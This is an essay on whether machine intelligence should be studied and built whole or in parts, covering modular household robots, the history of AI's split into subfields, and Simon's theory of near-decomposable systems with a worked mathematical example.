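# Holistic and decomposed research programmes on machine intelligence

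## What does it mean to study intelligence whole or in parts?

Researchers have mostly studied machine intelligence in parts. Some work on vision, others on language, planning or movement, and each group measures its progress with its own tests. This is a form of *decomposition*, which means dividing a system, or the work of studying it, into parts that people handle separately and join later. A *decomposed programme* studies or builds cognitive functions such as vision, memory or planning one at a time, while a *holistic programme* keeps the functions together from the start. Since the 1970s, some psychologists and AI researchers have objected that parts handled separately will not combine into a mind, because much of what makes a mind work lies in the connections between parts, which are lost when the parts are separated.

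### A household robot made of separate parts

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes a very clear case of decomposition. Its wheeled robot does only one task, which is to pick up an object that someone names and drop it somewhere else. The team trained none of the robot's abilities. The robot finds the object with image-and-language models that other groups had already trained, and picks it up with AnyGrasp, a grasping model from yet another group. A standard path-finding algorithm gets it across the floor, and a short hand-written rule handles the drop. The parts run in a fixed sequence: go to the object, grasp it, go to the destination, let go.

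The robot completed 58.5% of its jobs in 171 attempts across ten homes that were new to it. The figure rose to 82.4% when the team cleared away clutter and left out ambiguous or awkward objects. Each of the robot's parts is respectable, so the much worse performance of the whole needs explaining.

Some of the loss comes from multiplying the stages' success rates. The job fails if any stage fails, so three stages that each work 80% of the time complete the job only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Liu and colleagues make this point about their own modules. This loss occurs even when each part works as well in the kitchen as it did on the bench. Better parts, or a robot that detected its failures and tried again, would recover much of it.

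But some of the loss comes from parts that fit together badly. AnyGrasp was not designed for this robot's gripper, and it proposes grasps without accounting for the robot's body, so some are beyond the arm's reach. A good score for AnyGrasp on other hardware would not have predicted that. Only this sort of failure gives any support to the view that cutting intelligence into parts changes the parts. A low score for an assembled machine doesn't by itself show which sort of failure caused it.

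The robot also illustrates two terms that recur throughout the dispute. A *module* is a part with its own task that exchanges only limited information with other parts. An *interface* is what passes between two parts, and in what form. AnyGrasp is a module that passes on a grasp point, some dimensions and a confidence score. The user's words reach the robot's memory of the room as a list of numbers computed from the text, and this interface is sensitive to small changes in wording. A request for a "grey eye glass box" failed, while "grey eyeglass box" worked. Interfaces can also fail when the modules on both sides work correctly. *MoMaStage* (2026), a paper on robots that carry out long chores indoors, points out that one skill can succeed and still leave the robot in a state from which the next skill cannot start.

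### Four things that can be divided

Taking intelligence apart can mean any of four things. A researcher can divide the mind under study, hypothesising that human or animal intelligence consists of fairly separate faculties. A field can divide its labour. An engineer can divide the machine. An evaluator can divide the tests, scoring vision on one benchmark and planning on another.

None of these commits a researcher to the others. Liu and colleagues divided their machine into parts and inherited a division of labour, but their main test was of the whole system, and measured whether the object ended up where it should. They didn't have to believe that people have a grasping faculty separate from their eyesight. Conversely, a laboratory can train one large network and then score it separately on mathematics, coding and reading. *TiPToP* (2026) gives two very different kinds of robot controller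 the same inputs (camera images and the positions of the robot's joints) and requires the same output (actions) from both. One kind is a single trained network, and the other is a set of ready-made models joined to a planner. Because their inputs and outputs are the same, a single test can compare them however they work inside.

In practice, research programmes that divide the labour also tend to divide the tests. Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that the subfields of machine learning arose when researchers, lacking a usable definition of intelligence, picked out single human abilities and studied each in isolation. Each subfield then acquired its own datasets and contests, in which people spend hundreds of hours improving accuracy by half a percentage point. He accepts that the contests have been good for engineering but doubts whether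 they have brought anyone closer to joining the subfields up, and he thinks neuroscience has divided its subject in much the same way.

The critics don't always distinguish the four. Thórisson (2009), in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, says that he is attacking a method of development and can largely set aside whether the mind is symbolic, dynamical or made of a great many modules. He also notes that a program's structure need not match that of the mind it simulates. Both points seem right. But his case against the method relies on the premise that a mind's functions are densely interdependent, which is a claim about minds. If that premise were false, dividing the labour would do much less harm.

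### Three claims that come bundled together

Objections to decomposition usually contain some mixture of three claims, and it saves a lot of confusion to name them.

The *distortion claim* holds that a cognitive function studied in isolation differs from the same function inside the whole system. Thórisson compares the student of isolated functions to someone who hopes to understand an ecosystem from one lake and three species of animal. The household robot offers a smaller example. For a robot that only has to go and look at things, navigation means stopping at a safe distance. A robot that must also pick things up has to stop within arm's length, leave the gripper room to move, and still keep clear of the furniture. Liu and colleagues therefore scored each possible stopping place by adding up three penalties: one for distance from the object, one for crowding it, and one for nearness to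 obstacles, with eight times the weight on the last two. "Navigation" names a different problem once there is an arm attached. (Though it was a problem that a fairly short formula could handle, which is a point for the other side.)

The *success claim* is that holistic programmes are more likely to produce truly intelligent machines. In *Holistic Intelligence*, Thórisson and Nivel predicted in 2009 that joining hand-made modules "in a LEGO-like fashion" would yield machines only slightly more complex than those of the day, and that the effort of integrating the modules would then halt the work.

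The *control claim* holds that holistic programmes are more likely to produce controllable machines. Thórisson and Nivel make this claim in the same two-page paper, again using the example of a household robot. If a cat jumps into the washing machine or a child pushes a screwdriver into a socket, the robot has to drop what it is doing and respond. They argue that this takes attention, learning and a sense of time that operate across the entire system. They call these *transversal functions*, functions that affect most of a system's other operations, and say that a robot without them would be extremely dangerous around people. They argue from examples and report no experiment.

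It is tempting to treat the three as one thesis, but any of them can be true while the other two are false.

If only the distortion claim is true, a psychologist who studies human memory in isolation gets it wrong, but engineers may still build an intelligent machine from parts that work quite unlike those of the human mind. They may also find that machine easier to supervise, because they chose how its parts connect.

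Even if every function worked the same in isolation as it does alongside the others, one large network might still outperform a machine assembled from separate parts, because nobody has to design the network's interfaces by hand. In that case the success claim would be true even though the distortion claim was false. The control claim might also be false, because if no part of the network has an assigned job, its owners have few obvious places to look when something goes wrong.

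Or suppose that very simple robots with a single, system-wide alarm response are the easiest kind to keep safe, but never learn to cook. Then the control claim would hold without the success claim. We also couldn't conclude anything about distortion, because an ability might be easy to study alone and still be risky to run alone.

The claims also call for different evidence. Testing the distortion claim requires comparing a function alone with the same function in place. Testing the success claim requires comparing the programmes' results, and the outcome depends on when one compares them. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), robots searched six real homes for objects under three kinds of control, all of which had succeeded about 80% of the time in simulation. In the homes, a system of separate learned modules succeeded 90% of the time, while a network trained as one piece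 fell from 77% to 23%. This seemed to count against holism. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure said that its humanoid robot, running a new neural network, had completed 56% of whole household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes that were not in its training data. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports these results, which come from the company and which independent reviewers have not checked. The tasks also differ from those of 2022, so the two percentages don't show which programme is more successful. But the company's results make it hard to keep citing the 23% as a fact about single networks in general.

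As for control, engineers traditionally hold that a system will work if its parts and interfaces work. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) argue in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* that this rule requires a clean separation between a component's inputs and its outputs. That separation may not exist for an intelligent machine, because its actions change its surroundings, which then supply its next inputs. If they are right, testing each part offers less reassurance than it does for ordinary machinery. This weakens the case for decomposed control, but it doesn't establish that a holistic programme would do better, because a machine built as one piece also acts on its surroundings.

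### Three kinds of holistic programme

"Holistic" describes at least three research programmes, which involve quite different day-to-day work.

One programme builds *complete agents*, which are systems, however simple, that sense, decide and act in their environment without a person supplying the missing steps. The usual reference is *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), which describes mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Researchers in this programme first get a simple agent to function in the real world and then add to it.

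Another aims for a unified *cognitive architecture*, a fixed set of memories, processes and control rules meant to produce all of an agent's cognition. Soar, a long-running system built around if-then rules, is a well-known example. Researchers specify the common machinery and try to show that it can handle many unlike tasks without special additions. Such an architecture may contain modules. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) describes agents with distinct components for causal learning, memory management and other functions, which read from and write to the agent's memory. The programme is still holistic because a single design has to account for all the components together.

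The third relies on *end-to-end training*, which adjusts a whole network at once on the final task, with no hand-set boundaries between stages. *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states the idea unusually bluntly. The network should turn raw sensor signals into raw motor signals, and people should design nothing in between. On this view, dividing the mind into functions is a habit of conscious thought, and a function that emerges in the network has no clear location and is only a label that people apply afterwards. The researchers' daily work concerns data, rewards and computing power.

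All three oppose perfecting vision, language and planning separately and joining them later, but they agree on little else. Thórisson and Nivel doubt that either subsumption architectures (Brooks's method of layering simple behaviours) or production systems (systems of if-then rules, such as Soar) will scale to general intelligence. Thórisson proposes systems that largely construct themselves out of hundreds of thousands of modules, each about the size of a small function in a computer program. Although he is one of the most insistent holists, he wants far more parts than his opponents do. He told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (2014), that he had spent close to two decades integrating systems of the kind he now criticises.

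### Where to cut, and when

Almost nobody in this dispute rejects decomposition outright. Brooks divides his robots by behaviour rather than by function, as others do, into parallel "activity producers" that each connect perception to action independently. Thórisson says he does not want to abolish divide-and-conquer, and Ott calls it the natural way to approach such a large problem. Even Cody and colleagues keep traditional decomposition for what they call the core of a neural network, the general-purpose operations that pass information from layer to layer. They do not apply it to the network's learned parameters and training data, which vary with the use.

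Recent robots show how much of the disagreement is about where to divide the system, and it would be odd to call any of the three designs below simply whole or simply divided. *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes an earlier Figure system, Helix 02, as a single neural network for the entire body. Older humanoids had separate controllers for legs and arms, and had to walk, stop and steady themselves before reaching. Helix 02 removes that division but has three tiers of its own: one for language and planning, one that connects all the sensors to all the joints, and one for balance that makes a thousand corrections a second. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) drops the middle tier from a similar design and lets a general vision-language model, itself a large trained network, call on a library of separate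 skills such as walking to a place or opening a drawer. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) starts from a network that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, hands the job of getting around the house to a conventional motion planner, and reports more completed tasks in simulation than the network managed alone.

It also matters when researchers divide a system into parts. Those who do so before any whole exists assume that later additions will fit. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) describes this as the working assumption of classical AI, borrowed from engineering in general, and presents it as doubtful because a new capability may require reorganising the old ones. Other researchers start from a working whole. Their standard method is *ablation*, which means removing or silencing a part to see what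 the rest of the system then does. Ablating a component can give a different answer about it than studying it in isolation. Thórisson reports that in two robot and dialogue systems from his own research, removing any one module broke the system, although the modules were small and neatly separated.

A less drastic test replaces a part instead of removing it. Liu and colleagues tried four grasping methods on their robot in three laboratory settings. AnyGrasp won easily, but a simple rule for reaching straight down came second, ahead of two learned models intended for general use.

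## How did research on machine intelligence split into separate subfields?

Researchers have divided intelligence into parts for as long as they have used the name "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They conjectured that people could describe every aspect of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and listed seven to start with: programming computers, using language, forming concepts in networks of artificial neurons, measuring how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. They hoped for a significant advance in "one or more of these problems" by the end of the summer, but did not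 discuss how to combine the solutions.

This list probably did not cause the later split. It mixes human abilities, tools and a branch of mathematics, and it omits vision and robotics, which grew into two of the main subfields, although the proposers did want machines to form abstractions from sensory data. The four proposers also meant to work together, though Brooks notes in an essay on the proposal that each then wrote his own plan of work. The Dartmouth group did pass on the assumption that a researcher can start with any aspect of intelligence and leave the rest for later.

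Early optimism made it seem harmless to assume that work on one task would advance machine intelligence as a whole. Open Philanthropy (2016), in a review of old forecasts, cites a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The same review cites a recollection that young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected to find the core of human intellect in great chess playing. Researchers who believed this could spend years on chess alone and still see it as work on the whole problem.

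### McCorduck's account

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, got to know the AI pioneers Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy at Carnegie Mellon University, as *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (2021) recounts. *Problems in AI research and how the SP System may solve them* (Wolff, 2021) quotes her description of how the field split. Vision, robotics, language processing, machine learning and decision theory broke away to pursue their own goals "in solitary splendor", then divided into smaller subfields whose researchers hardly communicated with one another for years. She writes that, for a variety of reasons, "not all of them scientific", each subfield settled for modest, measurable advances, while the founders' hope of a general machine intelligence shrank to something negligible and probably impossible.

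Wolff is promoting his own system, which is meant to unify the subfields, so he has a motive for quoting her. But he also quotes John Kelly and Steve Hamm of IBM, who report that specialists in one machine sense don't read the journals or attend the conferences of specialists in another. They say that even IBM's sensing experts don't interact much.

### Too many possibilities

One reason for the split was scientific and would have applied however the money was handed out. A problem-solving program has to search among possibilities, which multiply with every step. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, means examining about 1.5 million lines of play (35⁴), and looking eight ahead means examining more than two trillion (35⁸). Doubling the computer's speed adds only about a fifth of a move. But a program with enough chess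 knowledge to consider only the five best moves each time can look eight moves ahead by examining 390,625 lines (5⁸).

*Artificial Intelligence* (1972), an outside review of the field by the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, made this "combinatorial explosion" its general explanation for 25 years of disappointment. Lighthill found that programs succeeded when programmers built in a great deal of knowledge about one particular problem, and that programs designed to be general did badly on actual problems. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the possible structures of a molecule from mass-spectrometer readings. It succeeded because its makers had studied in detail how chemical structure affects such readings, knowledge that is no help in chess. If results depend on such specific knowledge, researchers who want results will work more closely with experts on their particular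 problem, such as chemists, and stop following work in unrelated parts of the field, such as robotics.

McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that some methods of reducing it were specific to one application while others were general. He thought the more pressing problem was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all, a problem common to chemistry, chess and conversation. So the explosion is a good reason for a researcher to learn one domain thoroughly, but it doesn't explain why researchers in different domains stopped talking to each other.

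Weak computers also contributed to the split. In his otherwise pessimistic 1972 assessment, Lighthill admired a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, that held a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. The program combined several functions, including parsing sentences, reasoning about what they meant, carrying out commands, and querying those that were impossible or ambiguous. Lighthill pointed out that a large computer was just sufficient for a slow conversation about this tiny world, and that the methods would run into a combinatorial explosion in a wider one. Researchers could make the problem more manageable by keeping several functions but simplifying the world, as Winograd did, or by studying one function in a less restricted world, as most of the subfields did.

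### Funders and the unity of the field

Lighthill's report both diagnosed the split and helped cause it. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report because applications for AI funding were increasing. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding, and warned that the result was only his personal view.

Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machine translation or theorem proving. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had achieved something respectable, though less than people had hoped, and that each had more in common with its neighbours (control engineering for A, biology and psychology for C) than with the other. Category B, which he called building robots, covered any device or program that imitates a group of human functions without doing a useful job.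 It was meant to link A and C, so the case for treating AI as one field rested on it, and this was where he found the worst failures. Even hand-eye coordination at a level an octopus can learn had proved very difficult to engineer. He forecast a "fission" over the next 25 years, in which the useful parts would join the fields where they were applied and the rest would lose prestige and then funding.

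McCarthy objected that the three categories left out what he considered the main subject, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application or animal. He wrote that playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. I think this is the stronger account of what a science of intelligence could be, but such study is hard to present to a funding body as an achievement.

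The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) went to the people who controlled funding, so its forecast could help bring about what it predicted. The council published it with comments by four other scientists, and support for AI in British universities shrank in the years that followed. The published version contains no costed recommendations, so the cuts can't all be attributed to Lighthill. Oddly, he also made a holistic argument in passing. He wrote that people with strong intellects and weak emotional drives are ineffective in the world, and that problem solving is no good until it is integrated with feeling, because nothing else shows which problems are the right ones. He took this as a sign of how far away general intelligence was, and still recommended that researchers stay close to particular applications.

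American funders reached a similar position in a different way. In 1966 a review by the National Academy of Sciences found that enormous spending on machine translation had produced very little of use. The robot Shakey is more relevant to the dispute over wholes and parts. Researchers at SRI in California built it between 1966 and 1972 to combine seeing, planning and moving in one machine, which worked in a few specially prepared rooms. Nilsson's account of Shakey in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) covers the search method A\*, the planning method STRIPS, a set of vision routines and the project's funding troubles. The Pentagon's research agency stopped paying for the robot, but researchers kept using A\* and STRIPS in other work for many years. Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, titled his chapters on the period that followed "Applications and Specializations".

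### Scores, conferences and reputations

McCorduck's remark about measurable advances fits the history of computer chess rather well. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy conceded that much AI research suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without identifying the mechanism responsible. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as though the programs were human players whose internal workings nobody could inspect. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what class of positions it had failed on, and how a later program might recognise that class.

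A contest can also lead researchers to study how programs work. McCarthy also describes how experiments with chess programs overturned a common assumption, shared by Lighthill, that a program's skill lay mainly in its formula for judging positions. Programs usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play. Researchers had to examine the programs themselves to discover this, and a table of scores gives them no reason to do so.

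Separate meetings then helped the division last. A young researcher whose papers go to vision reviewers has little to gain from building a robot that sees moderately well and also plans. Machine learning researchers held their first workshop in 1980. The main American vision conference began in 1983, the main robotics conference in 1984, and a conference on reasoning under uncertainty in 1985. These meetings came too late to have started the split, which Lighthill was already forecasting in 1972.

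Concern for reputation also played a part. McCarthy complained that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published failed predictions about what computers would soon achieve, and he wished they would express their hopes more cautiously. Nilsson thought the caution eventually went too far. In a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website, Nilsson says that a concern for "respectability" had a stultifying effect on some of his colleagues, who turned from mechanising human-level intelligence to building aids for human thought. This is one insider's impression, but it is a clear example of a non-scientific reason for changing research direction.

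### What the specialists achieved

The subfields produced results, some of which overturned Lighthill's judgements within a few years. In 1972 he reported that programs could learn to recognise a new speaker's words only for very small vocabularies, such as the ten digits. The Pentagon's research agency had just begun a five-year speech programme with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words, and Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met that target in 1976. Lighthill also considered recognising handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by 1998 a system developed at AT&T was reading several million bank cheques a day.

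Chess took longer. The best programs of 1972 played like experienced amateurs, and McCarthy lost a £250 bet that they would do much better by 1978. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* quotes McCorduck looking back over sixty years and marvelling at machines that could beat any human at checkers, then chess, then the quiz game *Jeopardy!*, then Go.

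Chess is also where the specialists' case is weakest. McCarthy had expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise and combine general "chess ideas", and he valued the game because such abilities would be useful elsewhere. Deep Blue relied mostly on special hardware that examined around 200 million positions a second. It won at chess but could do nothing else, so the specialists had reached their goal without finding the core of intellect that chess was supposed to require.

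McCarthy made a related point about Lighthill's favourite example of conventional engineering, an automatic landing system for aircraft. British authorities had accepted that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy replied that the system used radio signals to find its position and landed on a straight runway that somebody else had guaranteed to be clear. Landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would be harder. The system was so reliable partly because people had prepared the surroundings well.

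This history does not show whether the field would have done better if it had stayed together. The integrated projects of the period had small computers and lost their funding early, so their failure is weak evidence against integration.

### Attempts at reunion

By the mid-1990s several senior researchers wanted to return to AI's original goal of general intelligence. Nilsson, in *Eye on the Prize* (1995), argued that AI had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which are highly competent in one narrow area, and was now starting to move back towards general, humanlike competence. The new general programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people use tools. This is a fairly mild kind of holism, and the recent household robot in which a general model calls on a library of separate skills resembles his proposal.

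The field's own planning documents show how small a place integration had at the time. Grosz and Davis (1994) edited a report to the Pentagon's research agency that presented AI through applications such as intelligent simulations and teams of robots. "Coordination of Perception, Planning, and Acting" was one research area on its list, and perception appeared again as a separate one. Two years later Doyle and others divided AI into ten areas and put the construction of integrated architectures under cognitive modelling, the ninth. Joining the parts had become a specialty too. (Brooks was meanwhile attacking the whole list of subfields from the direction of robotics.)

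Some researchers tried to reunite the field by building integrated systems. In 2002 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set a challenge to build a robot that could attend its conference by finding the registration desk, signing in, getting to a lecture room and giving a talk. Five institutions combined their software in a robot called GRACE, which completed most of these tasks with some human help. In 2004 the association held a symposium on reaching human-level intelligence through integrated systems, and in 2006 its magazine published a special issue on the same theme.

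AI researchers still disagreed about methods in 2006. At a conference that year marking fifty years since the Dartmouth project, Pat Langley argued that AI researchers should return to the field's roots in psychology if they wanted to build human-level machines, while Eugene Charniak, who worked on language, said that statistics had taken over his subfield "because it works". Researchers in other subfields were also adopting statistical methods, so people who rarely met were coming to share some of their mathematics long before deep learning gave them a common set of tools.

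The people who cared most about the original goal gave it a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, loosely defines an AGI system as one that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. The preface contrasts this with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific tasks such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars, and puts most AI work at the time in that category. Nilsson had announced the move back to generality twelve years earlier, but if most work was still narrow in 2007, his announcement was at least premature.

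In March 2008 Goertzel, Pei Wang, Stan Franklin and others held the first conference on artificial general intelligence, at the University of Memphis. They wanted to bring the study of whole minds back to the centre of AI, but their conference became another specialised venue, with its own proceedings and, from 2009, its own journal.

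## When can a system be taken apart without distorting it?

How much scientific harm the split into subfields did depends on how strongly vision, memory and planning affect one another. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a general theory of systems that are close to separable. Simon calls this property *near-decomposability*, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with one another. The paper explains which questions about one part of such a system a researcher can answer without studying the rest.

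Simon accepted that someone who knows all the parts of a complex system, and the laws by which they interact, may still be unable to work out what the whole will do. He wrote that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist."

### Two watchmakers and a building

The best-known passage in Simon's paper is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one go, and if he puts down an unfinished one to answer the telephone, it falls to pieces. Hora puts together stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stops to answer the telephone, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

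Suppose the telephone rings during 1% of the steps in which either man adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 steps in a row without a call, which happens fewer than 50 times in a million attempts. Hora needs only ten in a row and succeeds in nine attempts out of ten, though he has to complete 111 subassemblies for each watch. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000 times (roughly 2.3 million steps per watch against 1,170), because Simon allowed Hora about five steps per attempt when most of his attempts run to the full ten. Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and his argument still holds with the lower figure.

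The parable is about how complex things come to exist. It doesn't show that anyone can study Hora's finished watch in pieces, since its wheels still have to drive one another. To illustrate when a system can be studied in pieces, Simon described a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Some hours later the cubicles within any one room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

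The building has the two properties that Simon attributes to all nearly decomposable systems. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them "in only an aggregate way". A room's temperature responds to the average temperature next door, and it hardly matters which cubicles there are warmer. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. The household robot's grasping routine depends on its navigation in much the same way, because the grasp depends on where the robot stopped and not on the route it took.

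### The result in matrix form

Simon had already proved these properties for a large class of systems with the economist Albert Ando. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, consider systems that change by a fixed linear rule. Write the state of the system at time t as a list of numbers x(t), and let a matrix M hold the strength with which each number influences each of the others at the next step, so that x(t+1) = Mx(t). The system is nearly decomposable if a researcher can order the numbers so that

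M = M* + εC

where M* contains only square blocks along its diagonal, one for each subsystem, and zeros everywhere else. C contains the links between subsystems, and ε is a small number that sets their strength. If ε is zero, the subsystems have nothing to do with one another.

A linear system's behaviour is a sum of patterns (eigenvectors), each of which grows or fades at a rate set by its eigenvalue. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* (Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, 2004) explains that when ε is small enough, the patterns and rates of M lie close to those of M*, and the system goes through distinct phases. Each subsystem first moves towards its own internal balance as though it were alone, and stays near it for a while. Then the weak links begin to shift the subsystems relative to one another, though each roughly keeps its internal proportions, and eventually the whole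 system approaches a common equilibrium. Simon and Ando proved that for any margin of error, a small enough ε keeps the system within that margin during the early phases.

*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) gives a compact version for matrices of probabilities. Multiplying such a matrix by itself a few times makes the rows within each diagonal block nearly identical. Many more multiplications make all the rows of the matrix nearly identical. The starting place within a block therefore soon stops affecting the probabilities, while the choice of starting block affects them for much longer.

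### A worked example

Four quantities are enough to show how large the error from isolation can be. Two of them, a₁ and a₂, form pair A, and b₁ and b₂ form pair B. Think of them as four cubicles in two rooms. The links have these strengths:

| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | – | 1 | e | e |
| **a₂** | 1 | – | e | e |
| **b₁** | e | e | – | 1 |
| **b₂** | e | e | 1 | – |

Each link pulls its two quantities together, at a speed equal to its strength times the gap between them. (Time runs continuously here, and the result of 1961 carries over.) The rate of change of a₁ is therefore

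(a₂ − a₁) + e(b₁ − a₁) + e(b₂ − a₁)

and the other three follow the same rule. Subtracting the equation for a₂ from the equation for a₁ shows that a difference within a pair decays at rate 2 + 2e. Averaging the two equations shows that A's average changes at 2e times the gap between the averages of B and A. B's average moves the opposite way at the same speed, so the gap closes at rate 4e.

Now start A at (10, 0) and B at (0, 0). A researcher who studies A alone will find that its members even out and that its average stays at 5 for ever. In the whole system, A's average is 2.5 + 2.5exp(−4et), which starts at 5 and sinks towards 2.5. With e = 0.01 it is 4.90 at time 1, so the isolated study overestimates it by only 2%. With e = 0.5 it is 2.84, and the isolated study is 76% too high. The overestimate also depends on how long the researcher waits:

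| Strength of links between pairs | Time 1 | Time 10 | Time 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 2% | 20% | 96% |
| e = 0.1 | 20% | 96% | 100% |
| e = 0.5 | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The error grows because the weak links continuously drain A, and the isolated version of A omits this drain. Link strength and time appear in the formula only as a product, so if the links are ten times weaker, a given error takes ten times as long to appear, but it still appears.

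Whether a part can safely be studied in isolation depends just as much on the question being asked. At time 100 with e = 0.01, the isolated study of A gives nearly twice A's true average, but it correctly shows that a₁ and a₂ have become equal to more decimal places than anyone could measure.

With e = 0.5, the differences within pairs decay at rate 3 and the gap between pairs closes at rate 2. These processes overlap, so there is no useful period when A has settled down but B hasn't yet affected it. With e = 1, both rates are 4 and every link is equally strong, so "pair A" is only an arbitrary label for two of the four quantities.

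The example also shows what Simon meant by an aggregate effect. B enters the equations for A only through the sum b₁ + b₂. If B starts at (7, −7) instead of (0, 0), A behaves exactly as before. A researcher can therefore study A in detail and represent B by a single changing number, without either isolating A or modelling everything.

Simon quotes the physicist Walter Elsasser, who had argued that the microscopic structure of a living cell cannot be "averaged out" because its influence eventually spreads to the cell's behaviour at every level. Simon answered that the details governing slow development can be separated from those governing fast metabolism. In the four-quantity system, each man would be partly right, because B eventually influences everything in A, but only through B's average.

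### How far does the result reach?

The theorem doesn't specify how weak the links must be in a particular case. Courtois's *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (1975) derives error estimates for systems that change by chance. The accuracy depends on both the strongest coupling between subsystems and how firmly each subsystem holds together. Two weakly linked parts can therefore be analysed separately with little error only if the links inside them are much stronger than the link between them.

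The original result also assumes a linear rule that never changes. In *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, Fisher (1963) obtained similar long-run results for one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices. Shpak and colleagues applied the linear result to evolving populations and found that it holds fairly widely if genes change only by mutation and mutations are rare enough. The conditions are hard to satisfy once organisms also recombine their genes. Minds are a harder case than either, because learning alters the strength of the links, so M would change while the researcher was trying to measure it.

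Simon found another difficulty in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so an economy looks nearly decomposable. But household consumption connects strongly to most of them, and parts with no direct link can still influence each other strongly through such a hub. Simon treated this as a minor qualification. It would be a major one for a mind if attention and the other transversal functions that Thórisson and Nivel describe connect as strongly to most of its parts.

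Finding out how strongly the parts of a system interact is a separate problem. Chemists can look the strengths up. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together are roughly eight to ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds that often act between molecules, so ignoring every link weaker than a covalent bond leaves separate molecules. Simon gives no comparable figures for mental functions. A researcher also cannot assume that neighbouring pieces of brain belong together because, as Simon notes, nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and very specific interactions over long distances.

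### Parts that add up and parts that reshape one another

An isolated part may give a wrong answer because isolation has changed it, or for some other reason. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson classify systems by how much the organisation of the whole determines what the parts do, which helps to distinguish the two cases.

*Aggregative systems*, whose behaviour is the sum of what their parts do, are at one extreme. Bechtel and Richardson take their tests for such systems from a fellow philosopher, William Wimsatt. One can swap the parts of an aggregative system, regroup them, or add a few more without changing the kind of behaviour that results, and the parts neither help nor inhibit one another. A moving herd comes close to meeting these tests, but the retina does not, because an active nerve cell there damps the activity of its neighbours.

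In a *component system*, the arrangement of the parts strongly affects what the whole does, but each part's behaviour still depends mainly on its own make-up. A researcher can study each part in isolation and then work out the behaviour of the whole from how the parts connect. Bechtel and Richardson identify component systems with Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

In an *integrated system*, the organisation helps to determine what each part does. Parts correct or feed back into one another, so a part on its own may have no identifiable function. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside cells, descend from organisms that once lived independently. They are now so integrated into the cell that, according to Bechtel and Richardson, nobody can understand how they function without considering the rest of the cell.

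Pair A in the worked example is not integrated in this sense, even when e = 0.5, because its internal link has strength 1 whatever B does. The isolated study went wrong because A was missing an input, and a researcher who supplied the right number in place of B would get the right answer. For A to be part of an integrated system, B would have to alter A's internal workings, for instance by weakening the link between a₁ and a₂ as B's average rose. A researcher who measured that link without B would then get a figure that was accurate only when B was absent.

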